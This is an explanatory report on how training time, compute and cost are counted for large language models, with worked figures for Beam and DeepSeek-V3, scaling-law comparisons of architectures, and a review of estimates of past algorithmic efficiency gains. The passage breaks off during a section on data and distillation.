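# Cutting the training time of advanced AI with new architectures: how the proposals work and what evidence their speed-up claims need

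## What determines how long a model takes to train

Training turns a neural network with random settings into a working AI model. For a large language model, this takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Researchers and companies regularly propose changes to the transformer, or replacements, that they say would need a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual training.

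A speed-up claim can refer to the arithmetic a training run performs, the time it takes, the money it costs or the data it uses. These four quantities are linked, but they often change by different amounts. In 2010 a group at Johns Hopkins University trained a small language model for 21 days, according to a table of training runs from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21.9 days as the length of the first training stage of Beam, a current model. That stage involved roughly 60 million times as much arithmetic as the 2010 run.

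### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. With this vocabulary, a token averages just under five characters of English web text, and the number 1234567 becomes the tokens 1, 234 and 567.

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. The loss is the average of these errors.

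Training repeats one cycle many times. The model makes predictions on a batch of text (the forward pass), and the software computes the loss. A backward pass then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly on its own. These slopes form the gradient. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters in a direction that should lower the loss, which completes one gradient step. Beam's early batches held about 50 million tokens each. If Reflection AI kept that size throughout, the run took about 470,000 steps of about three seconds each.

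A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 52 in Beam. In each layer, attention compares the token with earlier tokens and mixes in information from the relevant ones. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In most layers of Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of 256 parallel networks ("experts"), and a small router picks eight of them for each token. As a result, only 23.4 billion of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take part in processing any one token. These active parameters largely determine the amount of arithmetic.

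In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Developers usually follow this with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected and longer texts, and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and further gradient steps make the successful behaviour more likely. Beam's reinforcement learning run produced more than 100 million attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

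### Counting the arithmetic and the days

For pretraining, a short rule gives the total arithmetic to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed. The six is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. The forward pass uses two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass uses about four, because it calculates how the error changes with both the parameters and the intermediate results between layers. The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which Reflection AI puts at about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining. That share would be larger with much longer texts.

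Time follows by dividing the arithmetic by the speed of the machine:

T = C / (n × P × U)

T is the training time in seconds, n is the number of chips, P is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieves. In practice, U is well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Beam's report includes every number needed for the two formulas. With N = 23.4 billion and D = 23.8 trillion, C is about 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reflection AI used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips and took the peak of each to be 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the cluster could in principle perform 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At that rate, pretraining would have taken 2.8 days. Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% on average, counting the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, the calculated pretraining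 time is 15.5 days.

The estimate of 15.5 days is still short of the reported 21.9 days because the formula assumes that training never stops. Reflection AI counted 103 recoveries from failures, and after each one the run typically took about an hour to get back near full speed. The cluster also spent 1.7 days on other work. Overall, 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model, a share engineers call goodput. Dividing 15.5 days by 0.77 gives 20.2 days, about 8% below the real figure, which is reasonably close given that the inputs were rounded.

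Engineering fixes can shorten training considerably without changing the model, data or chips. Reflection AI relaunched the run with a batch of accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the steps, and goodput rose to 92.3%. If goodput had been that high from the start, the same calculation would give 16.8 days instead of 20.2.

### Scaling laws and the choice of size

Before committing to a large run, developers train a series of small models and fit a curve to their losses. Such a curve is a scaling law. Reflection AI used this form:

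L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss on text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants that the developer fits to the small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the loss falls towards the floor c, but it falls slowly. If b were −0.1, for example, halving the remaining distance to the floor would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. Reflection AI reports that its curve held across four orders of magnitude and that the full-size Beam's loss matched the curve's prediction.

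The law depends only on C, but a developer with a fixed C still has to balance model size against the amount of training text. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling the active parameters means halving the tokens. Loss is higher than necessary if the model is too large for the amount of text it is trained on, or too small to make full use of that text. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given C is called compute-optimal. Moving towards that split, known as Chinchilla rebalancing, was one of the two largest sources of past efficiency gains in experiments that Epoch AI reviews.

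Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model costs less each time somebody uses it. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model with almost the same training compute. Reflection AI advertises Beam largely on how little arithmetic it needs to produce an answer, and training a modest number of active parameters on many tokens is one way to reduce that arithmetic.

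### Compute, time, cost and data

Comparing those two models helps distinguish the four quantities. DeepSeek (2024) reported the model size, amount of data and chip-hours for its run (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and calculated the cost using an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The compute figures below come from the 6ND rule, and the cost for Beam is Reflection AI's chip-hours multiplied by DeepSeek's price.

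| Pretraining run | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Tokens processed | 14.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 2,048 H800 | 6,144 GB300 |
| Elapsed time | about 54 days | 21.9 days |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 3.23 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.3 million | $6.5 million |

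Compute is equal to within 2%. Beam's pretraining was 2.5 times faster only in elapsed time, which fell by 60%, while data rose by 60% and chip-hours by about 20%. The difference in cost was probably wider than the table shows, since the GB300 is a newer and more expensive chip.

Beam finished sooner because it trained on three times as many chips, not because the chips were newer. Each of its GB300s averaged about 290 trillion useful FLOP per second over the run, compared with about 340 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s. These figures are total compute divided by chip-hours, including downtime. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, while Reflection AI mostly used 16-bit numbers.

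The "Tokens processed" row counts repeated text. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones, each used 1.7 times on average. The cost row covers only the rent for the final run. DeepSeek's total of $5.576 million includes the short later stages, but the company states that it leaves out earlier research and trial runs.

### Where a saving can come from

Combining the two formulas gives T ≈ 6ND / (n × P × U), so every proposal for faster training has to change at least one of the variables on the right-hand side.

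Architectures mostly aim to reduce N, the arithmetic per token. Beam does this with experts, and would need 21 times as much arithmetic if it used all 501.3 billion parameters on every token. This does not mean that experts make training 21 times faster, because a model that used all its parameters would presumably reach a lower loss. A fair comparison would be based on how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss.

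A developer can reduce D by choosing text from which the model learns more per token, or by using an optimizer that makes better use of each step. Sirovatka and colleagues chose a newer optimizer, Muon, partly because it needs fewer examples than the usual one. Packing the same text into fewer tokens may help less than expected. The same team tried a tokenizer that cut the token count of English text by about 29%, but could not reproduce a corresponding improvement in the models trained with it, at least at the small scale of the test.

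P and U together determine how fast a chip actually runs. Simpler number formats raise P, and better software raises U. For Beam, replacing one routine that had been blocking communication between chips shortened each training step by 10%.

The remaining factor is n, the number of chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) went from 384 to 12,288 processor units on the Aurora supercomputer and kept about 90% of the ideal speed-up. Communication between chips eventually limits the gain from adding more. Adding chips shortens training without reducing the amount of arithmetic, and it usually raises the total cost.

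The symbols also interact, which shrinks many of the savings expected on paper. A design that halves C saves no time if it also halves U. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares small models (93 to 590 million parameters) matched in size and training length but with different numbers of experts. Those with 32 experts needed 1.69 times the chip-hours of those with one. Mean utilisation fell from 35.7% to 22.0%, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.62, so the amount of arithmetic hardly changed but the chips did it more slowly.

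### How large and how long current runs are

Published figures come mostly from open models, whose developers release the parameters. Trinity Large, described by Sirovatka and colleagues, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). These figures don't describe the most capable models. Beam, for example, trails the best open models on coding tests, according to Help Net Security.

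Even open developers rarely report in full how much compute they used or how long development took. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 open releases against a fixed list of criteria. Two met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, and two met the criterion for the duration of development. Others gave partial figures, such as chip-hours without clearly stating which stage they covered.

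For frontier models, the most capable at a given date, the best evidence is a trend based partly on estimates. Epoch AI studied 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they appeared, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch also argues that training runs should stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods for the whole run. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, and a run of length T must end on a fixed date, the useful training it achieves is proportional to T × e^(−rT), which is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch's central estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This gives r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year and a best length of 8.6 months. The trend would reach that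 limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

Faster progress in training methods therefore makes long runs less attractive. With a tenfold yearly improvement instead of the threefold one, the same calculation gives 4.6 months.

Developers probably do not plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of the theory's assumptions are false. The lengths of past runs were compatible with all but the shortest of the theory's upper limits, but the data did not support its account of how researchers behave. The nine-month figure is better read as the result of an economic argument than as an observed limit.

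Pretraining is also a shrinking part of the total, at least in the runs with published figures. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, used 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on some 10,500 chips, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as its pretraining used. Most of those chips were producing attempts at tasks rather than computing gradients, so 6ND does not describe the work. Beam's pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning add up to about 54 days. An architecture that made only the pretraining ten times faster would cut that to about 34 days.

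## How a training speed-up is measured, and why the number changes with scale

To claim that one design trains ten times faster than another, researchers need a rule for when the two models are equally good. The usual rule is to fix a level of performance, such as a loss of 2.5, and compare the training compute each design needs to reach it. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old design needs 10²² FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹, the gain is 5.

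Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term for improvements that developers add to a finished model, such as access to a calculator or a web browser. Different tests score these improvements in different units, so the team wanted a common one. They measure how well a model trained with compute C performs with the improvement, then estimate C′, the compute at which a model without it would do equally well. The gain is C′/C. The team ran no experiments and worked from published results, which often gave only a lower limit.

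Other researchers have since applied the ratio to training itself. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare training methods on small models. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the same ratio "efficiency leverage". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single number with a function, f(C). Training with the new method at compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with the old method at compute C. The gain of 5 at 10²² FLOP is then one value of the function, and the value at 10²⁵ FLOP may be quite different.

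Compute-equivalent gain compares FLOP, not days or dollars, so software that only raises hardware utilisation has a gain of 1. Published figures sometimes mix these measures. Sanderson and colleagues define the gain in FLOP, but their estimate of about 11 for DeepSeek-V3 over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a ratio of chip-hours on two different chips.

### Parallel curves and curves with different slopes

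Whether f(C) stays constant depends on the scaling laws of the two methods. In the law L(C) = aCᵇ + c, the first term is called the reducible loss. If we write b as −α, this term becomes aC^(−α), which falls faster as C grows when α is larger. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line with slope −α. The floor c depends on the text rather than the model, so two methods tested on the same text should share it.

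Let a₁ and α₁ describe the old method, and a₂ and α₂ the new one. The two methods reach the same loss when

a₁C^(−α₁) = a₂(C/f(C))^(−α₂)

and solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the gain does not depend on C, and the new line is the old one shifted to the left. Because α is small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large gain. With α = 0.1, a reducible loss 7% lower at every scale means a gain of about 2.

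If the new method has the steeper line, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α₁/α₂ = 0.8, f(C) is proportional to C^0.2. Compute rises a millionfold from 10¹⁹ FLOP (a small research run) to 10²⁵ FLOP (about three times Beam's pretraining), so the gain rises by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16. A method that looked twice as efficient in the small run would be about 32 times as efficient in the large one.

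If the ratio is reversed to 1.25, f(C) is proportional to C^(−0.25), and the gain shrinks by a factor of 32 over the same range. The table gives the gains of three hypothetical methods over the same older method.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Parallel lines (α₁/α₂ = 1) | New line steeper (α₁/α₂ = 0.8) | New line flatter (α₁/α₂ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 10²¹ | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
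| 10²³ | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 32 | 0.32 |

A team that tested all three at 10¹⁹ FLOP would choose the method with the flatter line. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that method would need about three times as much compute as the one it replaced.

Researchers have found that some gains grow with scale and others shrink. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, relative to models that use all their parameters on every token, grows with compute. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached the lower loss.

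The benefit of data filtering can reverse as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. The test deliberately used scarce text, so models were trained on the same pages many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a similar reversal in models trained on images with captions and attributes it to repetition, because a small, carefully chosen dataset loses value each time the model trains on it again.

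The gain need not follow a simple power of training compute, C. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching from the Kaplan rule to Chinchilla's later split of compute between model size and text. The Kaplan rule put more of the compute into model size. If Chinchilla's scaling law is correct, the formula gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸ and 18 at 10²⁴. Someone who measured only at the two smaller scales would conclude that the gain was disappearing.

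When the gain changes with scale, a report of it must also state which method's compute is fixed. Gundlach's f(C) fixes the old method's compute, while Davidson's procedure fixes the new method's. For the method with the steeper line, the gain is 32 if the old method uses 10²⁵ FLOP and 75 if the new method does. The second figure is higher because the old method would need 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the loss that the new method reaches with 10²⁵, and the lines are further apart at that larger scale. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid but warn against comparing a figure based on one with a figure based on the other.

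### Targets, reference methods and combined gains

When the speed-up is measured at a target loss, a lower target corresponds to a row further down the table. For the same LSTM (the older type of network that transformers replaced) and the same transformer, Gundlach's gain rises from 7.9 to 29 when the target for the reducible loss drops from 3.4 to 2.5.

Speed-up figures based on test scores can be much more extreme. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute raises the old method's score by one point on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test, and that a new method raises both scores by six points. To match the new method, the old one would need 10⁶ times as much compute on the mathematics test, but only 10^0.6, or about 4, times as much on the reading test. The mathematics figure is so large mostly because extra compute improves scores on that test very little.

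Minerva is a Google model that had extra training on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues used a simple fitted line to estimate the gain from that extra training, which came to 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 5 on GSM8k, a set of school word problems. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the estimates rose to 1.2 million and 6. The team calls some of these figures implausibly high and points out that researchers may pick the tests on which their own method looks best.

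The size of the gain depends as much on the choice of old method. Suppose a company reports a tenfold gain over the original 2017 transformer. If its competitors' current design already has a fivefold gain over that transformer at the same loss, the company's gain over current practice is twofold.

A distant reference can make a developer appear to progress steadily when it has invented nothing. If a developer keeps one design for five years and quadruples its training compute every year, the gain of its models rises by 41% a year (4^0.25) relative to an old method with α₁/α₂ = 0.8, but stays constant relative to a method with a parallel line. In the projections of Gundlach and colleagues, one sequence of mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary transformers.

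Speed-ups that researchers measured separately may not multiply when the methods are combined. Suppose half the compute of a training run goes to duplicate pages from which the model learns nothing new. One method deletes duplicates, and another skips passages that the model already predicts well. Either method alone halves the compute, but using both saves no more because they remove the same duplicate pages.

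Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 for a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7. They suspect the product is inflated because they measured the separate gains by replacing single components of a modern model with older ones, which may have worked badly with the remaining components. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) found yearly gains of 1.24 from changes to models and 1.51 from changes to training text. These multiply to 1.87, but the measured joint gain was 1.57 a year. Over the six years of the study, the multiplied figure compounds to a gain of 43 and the measured one to 15.

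### When a lower loss does not mean a better model

Comparing two models' losses on the same held-out text works well if the models share a tokenizer, a training set and an objective, but it becomes unreliable if any of the three differs. Mohri and colleagues prefer loss to common question-answering tests because it correlates with performance on such tasks and fluctuates less.

The tokenizer determines the unit in which loss is counted. Suppose one model splits a text of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The total loss is 500 for the first and 480 for the second, so the model with the higher loss per token predicted the text better. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens gives 0.50 and 0.48, which can be compared directly.

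Differences in training text are harder to correct for. The wording of weather reports is so repetitive that a model trained only on them could reach a very low loss on new ones and still be unable to summarise a contract. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested every model on the same three collections of text, none of which was the training set. This is fairer, though it still favours training data that resembles those collections.

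Patel and Han used scores on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. This measure has its own bias. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did much worse than a plain collection of web pages, probably because little of its specialised material helps with everyday questions in English. Patel and Han also found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, GPT-NeoX's 2022 training recipe had a better loss than GPT-2's 2019 recipe on the same held-out text but a worse OLMES score. They think noise in the test may explain the worse score, since the newer recipe scored higher at every smaller scale.

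Training objectives can differ too. A model that fills in missing words can use the text on both sides of each gap, which is easier than predicting what comes next, so its loss may be lower than an ordinary language model's even if it is worse at writing. Comparing the two requires a task both can perform.

### Extrapolating from small runs

Researchers measure a speed-up by fitting a scaling law to small training runs of each method, then calculating how much compute each method would need to reach the same loss. Nobody trains a frontier-sized model twice just for this comparison. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) follows this procedure, with training settings tuned separately for each architecture. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for testing new architectures, uses five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest is about 1/33,000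 of the compute used to pretrain Beam.

Over such distances, small errors in the slopes become large errors in the gain. If the exponent 1 − α₁/α₂ is off by δ, extrapolating from C₀ to C makes the predicted gain wrong by a factor of (C/C₀)^δ. Suppose a team fits α₁ = 0.080 and α₂ = 0.100, but the true α₁ is 0.075. The error δ is then 0.05. At 100 times the compute of the small runs, the predicted gain is too low by a factor of 1.26, which is easy to miss. At a million times the compute, it is too low by a factor of 2.

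The slopes in Gundlach and colleagues' study have statistical margins of 0.001 or less, but the team expects larger errors from the choice of data and training settings. They tested what would happen if the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes were 25% (about 0.0065) smaller or larger. With the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP kept as measured, their estimate of the total efficiency gain up to 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 for the original slopes. When they changed the slope without holding any measured point fixed, the range widened to between 17 and 2.16 million.

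Taking the two slopes from different studies is riskier still. Gundlach's team fitted a slope of 0.093 for transformers, while the 2022 study that introduced Chinchilla scaling found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. Putting these values into the formula would produce a gain that grows about 240-fold between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, even though both slopes describe transformers. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures for high-energy physics, lists other reasons why published scaling laws disagree. Some studies leave part of the model out of the parameter count, some use training schedules that do not suit their smallest runs, and some tune some models more carefully than others.

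Estimates for the same kind of method can therefore differ widely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares Tian's gain of 7 for mixture-of-experts models at 10²² FLOP with another group's gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both groups found that the gain grows with compute, so the larger figure at the smaller scale must come from differences in the designs, baselines or fits. Epoch AI also objects to long extrapolations because a difference in slope between small models may change at untested scales, a problem that better fitting would not remove.

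## What past gains in training efficiency came from

According to a widely cited estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers nearly everything developers changed in those years, including how they divided compute between model size and the amount of training text, so it can't be compared directly with a hundredfold gain claimed for one new architecture. Researchers who tried to trace the total to individual changes attributed most of what they could explain to one architecture, the transformer. Most of the other changes they tested contributed less than a factor of two each.

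### Estimates of the yearly rate

The most direct measurement comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented popular models that came after AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws to results on the same image test. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months (a 2.5-fold drop each year), and that better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as more compute did.

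Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the statistical approach to text. They gathered the losses of 231 models on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection, and fitted a scaling law with two growth rates added:

L = A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

N and D stand for parameters and tokens as before, t is the number of years since a reference date, and A, B, α and β are constants. As methods improve, the effective number of parameters grows at rate g and the effective number of tokens at rate h. A model with N parameters in year t therefore performs like one with N·e^(gt) parameters at the reference date. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at rate g + h.

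In the fitted model, the compute requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That rate gives the total reduction of 22,000-fold. Over the same period, the reduction would be about 9 million-fold if the requirement halved every 5 months and about 300-fold if it halved every 14 months.

Those texts are of little use for comparing the skills of recent models, and most newer tests become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

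capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, this means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The weak point is k, which comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models with only four models in each. Using the k from Llama 2 gives a rate of about 4 a year, while using the k from Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The team's overall range is 1 to 50.

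Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated a higher rate. Anson Ho's 2026 survey of estimates for Epoch AI lists Scher's median as 16-fold a year and his overall guess as 20-fold. Scher chooses a level of capability and tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. This measures catch-up, the decline in the compute needed to match what somebody has already achieved.

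Trend lines for training efficiency can be badly wrong when there are few models at each level of performance. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Ho's best guess in the survey is 10-fold a year, including the stages after pretraining. He adds that the number might change from day to day.

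| Estimate | Subject | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | not available |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, many tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, MIRI | Language models, catch-up | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
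| Anson Ho, 2026 | Language models, all training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The ranges may still be too narrow, because several of these estimates, including the 22,000, assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill criticised this assumption in 2025. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the improvement from methods is wrongly attributed to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with little compute make up for it with better methods, the estimate is too high. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that growth might be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 paper estimated. The 2025 paper avoids part of the problem by measuring k within one family of models, but this leaves only 12 models to measure it with.

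A several-fold yearly gain in training efficiency remains plausible, partly because comparisons between individual models support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this difference, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year.

Higher rates are harder to reconcile with the changes developers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if training efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Both are transformers, and Ho doubts that the differences in their designs could explain so large a gain.

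### Tracing the gain to individual changes

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each part of a layer, instead of those that leave it | 1.87 |
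| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the feed-forward network's activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

The team then built a "retro" transformer that combined old versions of the activation function, rescaling, position encoding and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the team measured 1.33 times.

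Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave the combined gain of 7.9 described in the previous section, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for changes the team did not test (2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers) gives a total of about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

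The missing factor may come from scale. The gain is 7.9 at a loss that a transformer reaches with only about 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 29 at the lower loss target in the previous section. The fitted slopes are 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer, so nearly all of the change in slope came with the transformer itself rather than with the refinements after 2017.

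An LSTM reads one token at a time and has to compress everything it has read into a fixed set of numbers, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly. This difference probably matters more as a model becomes good enough to use distant context, though the experiments do not test that explanation.

According to the fitted curves, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer improved training efficiency by a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. This is close to the factor of 60 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, and somewhat above the range of 20 to 50 that Sanderson and colleagues estimated at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain grows to a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach's team takes as the budget of a notable model in 2023.

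Chinchilla rebalancing, the other gain that grows with scale, involved no new architecture. Under the 2020 Kaplan rule, parameters grew as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Later researchers traced the rule's error to small test models, a parameter count that left out the token embeddings, and an unsuitable warm-up period at the start of training.

Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer following the Kaplan rule would spend 10²⁴ FLOP training a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters on only 140 billion tokens. With the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would train a model of about 41 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The reducible loss would be 0.34 with the Kaplan rule and 0.22 with the Chinchilla rule, which accounts for the 18-fold gain given in the previous section.

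At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the factor is 3.7. Nobody knows how closely most developers followed either rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

The other changes in the team's account multiply to 2.6, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts that the team took from the literature. The product 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 is roughly 3,400, or 3,360 before rounding. Because the factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms: ln 352 is 5.86, ln 3.7 is 1.31 and ln 2.6 is 0.96. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the sum, and the switch from LSTMs alone makes up 72%. The combined gain falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which the team suggests could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the slopes.

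The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight chips. The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is roughly 65,000 times larger. A modest error in the slopes can change the total about tenfold, as described in the previous section.

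Poor tuning of the LSTM could also exaggerate the gap. With the dropout settings from the LSTM literature (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training), a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. The team removed dropout, but other tuning problems may remain, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few did the same for LSTMs.

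Earlier versions of the study gave other totals. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* quotes 6,930, and Epoch AI describes a total of more than 20,000 when extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP.

If the extrapolation is roughly right, part of the measured yearly progress was a side effect of larger training runs. The compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, much as in the previous section's example of a developer that never changes its design. We can't tell from the older data how much of the trend this explains. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their 2024 model with different or changing slopes, and these predicted the held-out results almost as well as their preferred version, which had fixed slopes.

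### Better data and distillation

Gundlach's experiments trained every model on the same web text, so they could not detect gains from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He considers the architecture and training setup of Alibaba's Qwen3 practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to a larger set of training data that is much closer to the tasks models are tested on.

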